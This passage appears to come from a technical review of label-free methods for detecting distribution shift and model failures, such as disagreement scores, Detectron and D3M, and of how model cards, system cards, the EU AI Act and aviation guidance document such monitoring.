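Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The ensemble must be calibrated on the data whose error rate is unknown, and checking that calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly. For example, if the true error rate is 20%, the rate measured on 200 labelled photographs would usually be within 6 percentage points of it. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

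Kirsch and Gal also show that the average disagreement rate is the error rate expected from the ensemble's own probabilities. The equality therefore means little more than that a model's error rate can be predicted from its probabilities if they are accurate. This also holds for a single network that outputs probabilities.

Calibration does not necessarily carry over from old data to new. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On both datasets, it also worsened as they included images with more disagreement. Calibration is therefore least reliable on new data and high-disagreement images, where a warning matters most.

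However, the difference between disagreement and error levelled off in the same experiment, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore still be a useful indicator in practice, although the calibration theory doesn't explain why.

In *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023) found a similar limit for a method that uses many pairs of models. The method measures how disagreement changes from ordinary to corrupted images and assumes that error follows the same line. The relationship between disagreement and error weakened as calibration error increased, whether the researchers compared only the models' top answers or their full sets of probabilities.

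### Estimating accuracy from transformations

Disagreement across transformations needs only one model, but the calibration argument doesn't apply to it because that argument requires a second, independently trained network. The evidence for using it to estimate accuracy comes from observed correlations.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, define a score called effective invariance. If the original image and its transformed version get the same top answer, with probabilities $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_t$, then

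$$\mathrm{EI} = \sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t}$$

If the answers differ, the score is zero. In the earlier three-class example, the top probability was 0.70 for the original and 0.60 for the flip, which gives a score of 0.65. The crop changed the answer, so its score is zero. Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a single figure for the model and requires no labels.

Deng and colleagues computed this figure for 150 ImageNet networks, using rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and compared it with accuracy. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.93 on ordinary ImageNet images and three shifted test sets. JS divergence also correlated strongly with accuracy on the ordinary images, at −0.86 (negative because a lower divergence means more invariance), but its correlation on the three shifted sets was between −0.30 and 0.13. Many outputs on difficult images are nearly uniform, which keeps the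 divergence low.

Those correlations compare different networks on the same images, which helps in choosing a network. Hospital B has one network and wants to know how its accuracy changes as the images change. Deng and colleagues tested six networks on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, and for each network the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy was above 0.90.

Even with a high correlation, the hospital would need several labelled datasets to convert a score into an error rate, and its new images would have to follow the same pattern. Networks trained with heavy augmentation departed from the pattern on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may behave differently, and they did not test images from new geographic regions.

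*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler score, which later work calls neighbourhood invariance. It is the share of altered copies of an input that get the most common answer. If the model calls seven of ten copies a mole and three a melanoma, the score is 0.7. Because the score uses only the model's answers, it also works for text.

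Ng and colleagues tested this score on more than 3,000 models that classified images, product reviews or pairs of sentences. Across more than 100 combinations of training and test data, models with higher scores tended to be more accurate, and the score outperformed competing measures in all but one comparison.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about Hospital B. Ng and colleagues predicted a model's accuracy by fitting a line to other models whose accuracy on the same test data they already knew, which requires labels for that data. They also trained some of the text models on partly wrong labels to get a wider range of accuracies. This can make a model both less accurate and less stable, so it may have strengthened the correlation.

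Both scores fail when a model repeats its mistakes, as models did on the retinal scans described earlier. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites neighbourhood invariance as a possible way to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, but still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge.

### Why a batch can reveal what one input cannot

A hospital may not need an exact error rate if it can tell that something has changed, which it can test for on a batch of photographs together. Schirmer and colleagues found that JS divergence between two models' predictions separated mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 60%. With a 5% false alarm rate, a score with this AUROC would catch about one corrupted image in ten.

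The average score of a batch of $n$ independent images has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of a single score, while a shift that affects every image moves the average by the full amount. The table assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 60% for single images and a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch.

| Images in the batch | Chance of detecting the shift |
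|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 50 | 81% |
| 100 | 97% |

Batch averaging loses its advantage when only a few photographs are unusual. Suppose one photograph in a batch of 50 shows an unknown disease, and such photographs score on average two standard deviations above the rest. A single-input flag would catch it 64% of the time, but the batch average would trigger an alarm only 9% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Single-input flags are therefore better for detecting a rare disease, while batch alarms are better for detecting a new camera that affects every photograph slightly.

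A batch alarm also does not identify which photographs the model got wrong. An alarm calibrated on unrelated photographs could go off too often when a batch includes several photographs of the same patient, because 50 photographs of five patients carry less information than one photograph each of 50 patients.

### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces Detectron, a batch alarm that trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one. Each new classifier must still give correct answers on the training data, but should differ from the deployed classifier on as much of the new batch as possible. This is difficult if the batch resembles the training data, because rules that work on the training data largely determine the answers on the batch too. It is easier if the batch is different, because many rules that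 fit the training data then give conflicting answers on the batch.

The training objective for a new classifier $g$ combines two kinds of loss:

$$\sum_{\text{training data}} \ell\big(g(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{new batch}} \tilde{\ell}\big(g(x), f(x)\big)$$

The first, $\ell$, penalises wrong answers on the training data. The second, $\tilde{\ell}$, penalises agreement with the deployed classifier $f$. For a batch of $n$ inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $1/(n+1)$, so that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right.

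Detectron trains several such classifiers in turn, each concentrating on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with $f$. It then measures the share of inputs on which any of them disagrees with $f$, and raises an alarm if that share is significantly higher than it is for ordinary samples. It can detect some shifts from as few as ten inputs. But it has to train new classifiers for each batch and needs the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

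### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, designed D3M to avoid both requirements. It trains the classifier with a last layer that represents a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. Sampling from this range gives slightly different versions of the classifier without further training. The monitor then works as follows:

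1. Draw a random batch of $m$ held-out ID inputs and record the classifier's usual answers, $\bar{y}_i$.
2. Sample $K$ versions of the outputs and draw an answer $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ for each input from each version's probabilities.
3. Record the highest disagreement rate among the versions:

$$\phi = \max_{k} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\big]$$

4. Repeat this for many ID batches and take a high percentile of the recorded rates as the threshold.
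5. Compute $\phi$ in the same way for each new batch during use, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

For example, suppose the highest disagreement rate is below 16% in 95% of ordinary batches of 50 photographs. If one sampled version differs from the usual answers on 11 of 50 new photographs, the highest rate is at least 22%, so D3M raises an alarm.

Versions that differ only in their last layer mostly agree. To get more variety, Nguyen and colleagues adjust the temperature and draw random answers instead of taking the most likely one, so low confidence can raise the disagreement rate even if all the versions have the same top answer.

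The table shows how often each method detected a shift that reduced accuracy. The data are heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
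| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph nodes | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detectron did better in six of the nine comparisons, so D3M is more convenient but often misses more shifts. D3M's results also varied widely between training runs, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged only the runs that kept false alarms on ID data below the target. A hospital could check its false alarm rate in the same way, since this needs only ordinary inputs, but it might have to train the model more than once.

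An alarm should also not go off when a change is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. Patient records had changed since 2017, but the model's performance had barely dropped. D3M did not flag these changes, while methods that measure only how much the data have changed flagged them often. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the new data. Performance fell, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew.

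Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts without flagging harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift that a hospital cannot check without labels.

Neither team tested a similar alarm based on transformations, such as the average disagreement between photographs and their mirror images. Such an alarm would only show when some diagnoses need checking, like the old threshold that Hospital B keeps for monitoring.

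Without labels, none of these methods can detect when the correct answers change but the inputs don't. If doctors adopted new criteria for diagnosing melanoma, the photographs and every disagreement score could stay the same while the classifier's error rate rose.

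## What do model cards and system cards record now?

None of five published templates for documenting AI systems has a field for a disagreement score, though a developer could describe the score under existing headings. In practice, many developers leave out more basic information, such as which inputs a model cannot handle.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page document with each trained model. They mainly wanted to reveal differences in performance between groups of people, such as the higher error rates of some face-analysis systems on darker-skinned women. Their template has nine sections. The last column of the table lists where the developer of the skin classifier could put information about unfamiliar inputs.

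| Section | Content | Information that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | developer, date, version, type of model | the version that a threshold belongs to |
| Intended use | intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses | dermoscope images of four diagnoses only |
| Factors | groups, instruments and environments that affect performance | camera and lighting |
| Metrics | performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty of results | the threshold for an OOD alarm |
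| Evaluation data | datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | smartphone photographs used as a test |
| Training data | the same details where possible | the reference distribution |
| Quantitative analyses | results for each factor and for combinations | false-alarm rate for each camera |
| Ethical considerations | sensitive data, risks, precautions | harm from missing an unknown disease |
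| Caveats and recommendations | gaps in testing, further advice | cameras and diseases not tested |

The template has no prompt about whether the system can detect an unfamiliar input or how often it raises a false alarm, though some prompts cover related topics. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning users if a model is unsuitable for certain inputs, such as texts shorter than 100 tokens. They recommend testing a model on difficult cases as well as typical ones, so the developer of a workplace system might also test it on children. They ask developers to report the value of any decision threshold and the reason for choosing it. They mention KL divergence as a way to compare scores across groups of people, but not to compare a model's outputs for two versions of one input.

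"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector, which shows how much a completed card can leave out. The card lists camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that may affect performance, but gives results only for age and gender because the dataset has no labels for the others. The training and test images also come from the same collection of celebrity photographs. The card therefore indicates that a new camera might cause errors, but not how many or whether the system would give any warning. It states a decision threshold of 0.5 for classifying a face as smiling, but no threshold for detecting unfamiliar images.

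### FactSheets

IBM researchers proposed a longer template for whole AI services, which may combine several models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, based it on the declarations in which manufacturers state that a product meets a standard. Its questions fall into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage, which means the history of the data and models. Under safety, a set of questions on "concept drift" covers:

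- how well the service is likely to perform on data with a different distribution, and any tests of this
- how the supplier monitors performance over time
- whether the service can check for differences between its training data and the data it receives in use
- whether it alerts the user to such differences

The last two questions are directly about detecting unfamiliar data, which no part of the model card template covers, but they leave out how the detector works, where its threshold is and how often it raises false alarms. A supplier could truthfully answer "yes" to both if its detector flags single photographs or if it compares averages each month, although these methods are suited to finding different problems.

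Arnold and colleagues filled in the template for an invented fingerprint service. The supplier admits that data from other types of sensor will cause "extremely poor performance", and that the service does not check for differences between training and usage data. A customer would learn from this that the service can fail badly without warning. But when asked how it monitors performance over time, the supplier answers only "Proprietary".

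Arnold and colleagues also want suppliers to issue a new version of the FactSheet after every change to the service and never to delete earlier test results. This would suit disagreement thresholds, because they depend on the model and the input transformations. IBM's *AI Factsheets* is now a software product, and from version 5.3.0 IBM supports it only as part of watsonx.governance.

### What developers fill in

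Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the model card template. Of these, 50 came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 28 from companies and 54 from the code-sharing site GitHub. The GitHub documents included 30 that did not claim to be model cards.

Eighteen of the 22 types of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems or gave measurements to support their statements. A third of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points.

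More than half of the cards described the model's intended inputs, but most of these descriptions were vague. One card listed Dutch text as its model's training data without specifying whether this meant news, reviews or social media. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, was a rare exception. It gives the expected image size and warns of problems with dark scenes, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and objects more than 20% hidden. Buyers can compare these limits with their own images.

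The study counted information as present even if it was incorrect or incomplete, so its figures overstate how well models are documented. None of the 22 questions concerned decision thresholds or OOD detection, so the study does not show how often developers document them. The sample dates from around 2022, and practice may have changed since.

Headings in a model card can influence what developers think about. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that shows the model card sections beside a developer's code, and tested it with 16 participants. Those who used it thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical issues. A heading for unfamiliar inputs might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test one.

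*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Developers may therefore also have a practical reason to publish a card, though not necessarily to record the model's weaknesses in it.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

The closest existing template to one for unfamiliar inputs is the Industrial AI Robustness Card. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, designed it for models that process time series, such as sensor readings from a factory. They argue that model cards and FactSheets specify what to document but give little guidance on how to measure it. Their card has sections for general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations, each linked to provisions of the EU AI Act. It also comes with a procedure for producing the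 evidence:

1. Define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the model should work. A developer can set an acceptable range for each sensor, or use a smoothed estimate of the training data's distribution to find its outer edges.
2. List stress scenarios, preferably from real data, such as particular machines or production batches. If real examples are scarce, simulate sensor faults or noise.
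3. Measure how far the data in each scenario lie from the training data.
4. Test the model's accuracy and uncertainty estimates on ordinary data and in every scenario. For simulated faults, increase the severity step by step and record how quickly performance falls.

For step 3, Windmann and colleagues suggest two distances. Let $F(x)$ be the share of training readings at or below $x$, and $G(x)$ the same share for the new readings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares, and the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the total area between the two curves:

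$$D = \max_x |F(x)-G(x)|, \qquad W = \int |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx$$

Suppose the training temperatures are spread evenly between 20°C and 30°C, and a fault adds a constant to every reading:

| Added by the fault | $D$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.2 | 2°C |
| 20°C | 1 | 20°C |
| 40°C | 1 | 40°C |

The first distance cannot exceed 1, so it does not distinguish the two larger faults. The second distinguishes them, but its value depends on the unit of measurement, so it is hard to compare a temperature sensor with a pressure sensor.

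Both distances compare groups of readings, so they cannot show whether a single new reading is unfamiliar, though the ranges from step 1 can. Distances computed one sensor at a time also miss changes in how sensors relate to each other. For example, if temperature and pressure normally rise together and a fault makes one rise as the other falls, the distribution for each sensor can stay the same. Neither distance uses the model's outputs, so a large value does not mean the model's answers have become less accurate.

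The uncertainty measures in step 4 do use the model's outputs. They include calibration error for classifiers and coverage for forecasts. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the model's predicted ranges. If coverage is 90% on ordinary data but only 70% after a sensor fault, the card will show that the calibration did not hold. Model cards and FactSheets do not specifically call for this comparison, which is similar to testing whether Hospital A's threshold works at Hospital B.

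Windmann and colleagues demonstrate the card on a model that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. The model is a "soft sensor", which estimates a quantity from other measurements so that a plant needs fewer slow and expensive laboratory tests. The card's interactive plots compare the training data with each stress scenario and show how different versions of the model perform. Most of the work went into organising the data and scenarios, after which software could generate the card. The fermentation data came from a simulation, so the example doesn't show how well the model would work in a real plant.

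The published procedure does not include a disagreement score. The developer adds noise to the readings, which resembles a transformation, but then compares each forecast with the true concentration rather than with the forecast for the unaltered readings. Comparing the two forecasts would take little extra work, because the developer has already produced both. It would also need no laboratory measurement, so a plant could do it while the model is running. The noise would have to be mild enough that forecasts for ordinary batches stayed stable.

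A developer could include such a score under the card's uncertainty heading, which leaves the choice of method open. But the procedure does not require a threshold for drift alarms or a false-alarm rate, so the entry might still lack the figures a user needs.

### Rewording, random seeds and the conditions of a test

For language models, the most detailed reporting rules on prompt variation come from work on fairness. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, propose a Fairness Card for generative models. One of its eight mandatory fields covers the test procedure, where developers report their prompts and how they paraphrased them, the random seeds, the number of outputs per prompt, the randomness settings and the treatment of refusals.

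Their experiment with one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shows why these details matter. They used four kinds of request to ask it for texts about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women in four occupations. They worded each kind of request five ways and ran each wording at two levels of randomness with five seeds, producing 3,200 texts. The table gives the share of texts with stereotyped keywords for the group with the highest share.

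| Request | Highest share |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| Summarise a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

A rule that flags any share above 5% would fail the model on three of the four requests and pass it only on the memo. When the same prompts were run with different random seeds, the highest share ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

This experiment does not measure disagreement across rewordings as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. A story and a memo are different tasks, so their outputs should differ. The five wordings of each request are closer to transformations, but the figures reported above are averages across those wordings. The reporting rules would still be useful for a disagreement score, because anyone repeating a rewording test would need the same details.

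*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template covers the evaluators, what they tested and how, their access and resources, their independence, and any outside review. It also includes the evaluators' justifications, assumptions and limitations. The checklist has no questions about rewording, random seeds or alarm thresholds, but it has one about which changes would make the results obsolete, such as a system update or a new setting. A new camera would make a disagreement threshold obsolete in this way.

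| Template | Limits on use | Tests on unusual inputs | Monitoring during use | Rewording and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | out-of-scope uses, instruments, environment | recommended | no field | no field |
| Arnold and colleagues | unsuitable uses | performance on different data | drift checks and alerts | no field |
| Windmann and colleagues | operational design domain | stress scenarios | data drift | seeds for training and data splits |
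| Staufer and colleagues | intended setting | choice left to evaluators | plans for later monitoring | no field |
| Vladimirova and colleagues | out-of-scope uses | several kinds of prompt | fairness after release | both mandatory |

### System cards

A system card is a document, longer than a model card, that a developer publishes about a deployed AI system and its safety tests. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 documents from October 2023 to February 2025, including several system cards as well as technical papers and reports by outside testers. They scored each document on the nine parts of their template, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score across all documents and parts was 0.86.

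| Document | Date | Average score | Limitations | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 card | October 2024 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's o1 card | December 2024 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 paper | December 2024 | 1.44 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini card | January 2025 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

The scores measure how thoroughly a document reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A report that stated and justified a lack of outside review would get full marks for that part.

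Of the 20 documents, 18 discussed limitations and 12 discussed assumptions, usually in general terms. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access and resources, and 3 gave details of the evaluators' selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. None stated what would make its results obsolete. If a developer reported a disagreement threshold with the same omission, a user would not know which changes to the model or its inputs required a new threshold.

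Vladimirova and colleagues comment briefly on two later documents from 2025. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5 report includes results on BBQ, a test of social bias, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card emphasises safety and review processes. They cite both as examples of a wider problem, that developers acknowledge bias but describe their tests in too little detail for readers to compare results across systems.

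These assessments do not show whether system cards report sensitivity to rewording, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or the false-alarm rates of safety monitors. Vladimirova and colleagues' comments concern bias, and Staufer and colleagues did not score any of the three separately. A system card could therefore do well in Staufer and colleagues' review without giving users a way to judge an alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

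## What do laws and standards require to be documented?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they tested accuracy and robustness, what can reduce performance and how they monitor the system after sale. Several of these requirements could cover a disagreement signal, but none prescribes an OOD metric, threshold or false-alarm rate. European aviation guidance is more specific about operating conditions and the need to detect unfamiliar inputs.

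### Which systems, and from when

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its documentation rules apply mainly to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The second is AI systems that are products covered by the safety legislation listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if an outside body must assess the product. That legislation covers medical devices, so a skin classifier sold for diagnosis would be high-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment.

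Most of these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The amendment did not postpone the article on monitoring after sale, which is in a different chapter. But that article has little practical effect until the other rules apply, because the monitoring is meant to check whether systems still comply with them.

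Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore still use an undocumented skin classifier years after 2028. The amendment does not specify whether a new alarm threshold counts as a significant change in design.

For medical devices, some requirements may eventually come from product laws other than the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where such laws already give equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

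### Wording that could cover a disagreement signal

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 13 covers the instructions for deployers (the organisations that use the system), and Article 14 covers human oversight. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale.

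The last column of the table lists entries the developer of the skin classifier could make under each provision. The Act does not specifically mention these entries.

| Provision | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | design choices and their assumptions | why a flip preserves the diagnosis |
| Annex IV, point 2(f) | changes planned in advance | recalibration at each new hospital |
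| Annex IV, point 2(g) | test data, procedures, metrics and signed reports | false-alarm and miss rates |
| Annex IV, point 3 | limitations, risks and, as appropriate, input specifications | accepted cameras, diseases not covered |
| Annex IV, point 4 | why the performance metrics are appropriate | why AUROC alone is not enough |
| Article 12 | events relevant to risk and monitoring | each alarm, with its score and threshold |
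| Article 13 | expected accuracy and robustness, and what may affect them | effect of a new camera on false alarms |
| Article 14 | ways for people to monitor the system | the alarm and how to respond to it |
| Article 72 | performance data from actual use | monthly alarm rate at each hospital |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring an alarm. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, including by detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A disagreement score could help them detect such problems for single photographs. But the article requires this monitoring ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a developer could instead rely on staff training or a monthly check of average results.

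Annex IV mentions "outliers detection" once, as an example of how developers clean training data, so the mention does not require a detector that checks new inputs during use.

Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. It does not require a measure of disagreement, although "inconsistencies" might suggest conflicting answers to a photograph and its mirror image. Resilience and disagreement detection can conflict, because training a classifier to give stable answers weakens an alarm based on disagreement. A test report showing very stable answers could therefore be both good evidence of robustness and a sign that the alarm will rarely go off.

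The same article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. These measures could include a detector such as TriScore, but the article sets no minimum detection rate.

The Act's closest description of an OOD monitor is in a recital. Recitals explain the articles but are not binding by themselves. This one, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it detects certain anomalies or operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". These are examples of technical solutions, so a developer may choose others.

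### Missing metrics and standards

Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It does not specify whether this includes the error rates of a separate alarm. A developer could report the classifier's accuracy on the four known diagnoses and leave out how often the alarm misses cases of a fifth diagnosis. On a broader reading, the alarm is part of the system and its error rates belong in the declaration, especially if the developer relies on the alarm for human oversight.

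The EU AI Act largely leaves measurement methods to later work. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could fill the gap. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but Annex IV requires a developer that applies none to describe in detail how it meets the requirements. A future standard could therefore make a particular OOD test common practice without making it compulsory. For now, developers can choose tests that suit their systems, including those who use the Industrial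 AI Robustness Card and link its headings to the Act.

### Who sees the documents

Developers write technical documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale. Article 11 does not require developers to publish it. Smaller companies may provide the information in a simplified form that the Commission has yet to establish.

A hospital would mainly rely on the instructions for use. These must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or robustness and, when appropriate, specify the input data. If the developer knows that a new camera raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, there is a good case that the instructions should mention it, at least if the alarm counts as part of the system. But Article 13 does not require the instructions to include the calibration scores that the hospital would need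 to check the threshold.

The instructions must also describe, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. Under Article 12, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the purposes of these logs include identifying risky situations and supporting monitoring after sale. A log of disagreement scores would serve both purposes. If the system logged only the final diagnoses, nobody could find out later which photographs came close to the threshold.

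Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, some of which may come from deployers. This data could include changes in the alarm rate and results from a batch alarm such as D3M. Under the amended article, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary monitoring template by 2 September 2027, and can no longer impose a mandatory one. This gives developers more freedom to adapt monitoring to their systems, but may make alarm rates harder to compare across systems.

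### Leaving the operating domain or the training data

A developer can comply with a written limit on use and still lack training data for some permitted inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish breaching the limit from lacking the data, using the example of a system that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. The table adds the skin classifier for comparison and shortens "operational design domain" to "operating domain".

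| Problem | Traffic signs | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The input is outside the operating domain | a Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe | a smartphone photograph, if the instructions allow only dermoscopes |
| The input is allowed, but training data are scarce | a rare European sign | an approved dermoscope with few training images |
| The model did not learn from the data it had | a sign missed because of the training settings | a common type of melanoma that it misclassifies |

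Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" for all three problems. Most benchmarks would count the third as an error on an ID input.

The hospital needs different evidence for each problem. It can check for the first by comparing the model name recorded by the camera with a written rule. The second requires a comparison with the training data, and the third requires labelled tests. A disagreement alarm does not identify which of the three problems caused it, and the score can stay low for a smartphone photograph that the instructions forbid.

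Hodge and colleagues describe how such evidence fits into a safety case, which is a set of documents and linked arguments for why a system is acceptably safe. They argue that developers should maintain the safety case after deployment and log any violation that would invalidate it. In the hospital example, a safety case that assumes 5% false alarms would need revision once Hospital B recorded 20%. Hodge and colleagues also recommend that developers plan their response to an alarm in advance, including the immediate action, an impact assessment and the steps to fix the cause. Developers have no duty to follow these recommendations, which come from a research survey.

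### Aviation

Aviation has its own safety legislation. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. This duty does not itself require aircraft manufacturers to document an OOD signal.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific advice in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition of an operational design domain, which includes limits on the environment, the location and the time of day. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also stresses the need for robust OOD monitoring and recommends that training data represent a predefined operating domain.

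Their own study applies these ideas to a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The operating domain has four conditions:

- the runway has distinctive markings
- the aircraft is within the approach zone of exactly one runway
- the whole runway is visible
- the aircraft is landing in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather

The approach zone has numerical limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side. A monitor can check such limits directly using the aircraft's sensor readings.

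Training data can differ from even a well-defined operating domain. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images were inside the approach zone, so Dario and colleagues removed the rest. A detector calibrated on the full set could have treated images from outside the operating domain as normal.

### Three monitors for one landing system

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on the remaining images and added three monitors:

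1. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the approach zone. It does not check the weather or lighting, because the dataset has no record of weather or lighting conditions.
2. The second measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The third checks whether the detector's final-layer outputs fall within ranges seen for correct detections in training.

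Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The detector made at least one error on 20.2% of these images. They report each result as a share of all images. The table converts their figures into the share of errors caught, the share of correctly analysed images that were rejected, and the share of rejected images that contained an error.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
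|---|---|---|---|
| Approach zone | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model outputs | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of the images it rejected would contain an error. The first two monitors were barely better than that on these images. This test is harsh on the approach-zone monitor, which is supposed to reject an aircraft in the wrong position even if the detector finds the runway.

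Dario and colleagues regard the three monitors as complementary because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate results. But three monitors that rejected inputs independently should also catch about half the errors at these rates, so the result shows that the monitors overlap little but is weak evidence that each detects a different kind of problem.

The image-property monitor also shows how a threshold's rejection rate can change on new data. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cut-off. If the fitted distributions are accurate, even a 1% cut-off at both ends of all four properties should reject at most about 8% of training images. The monitor rejected 19% of the test images, which showed new runways and included some views from outside the approach zone.

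A second experiment added noise, blur, fog or extra brightness to the test images. With the mildest noise, the image-property monitor caught every error but also rejected almost every image the model got right, while the model-output monitor caught only 12% of the errors. With a medium level of one type of blur, each monitor caught about 16% of the errors.

The fog results depend on what counts as a false alarm. At the medium fog level, the detector was still right on 74% of images, and the image-property monitor rejected 79% of all images. Dario and colleagues count rejections of correctly analysed images against the monitor. But their written operating domain excludes fog, so a pilot following it would want the system to reject these images. A reported false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the developer specifies whether it counts rejections of correct answers outside the operating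 domain.

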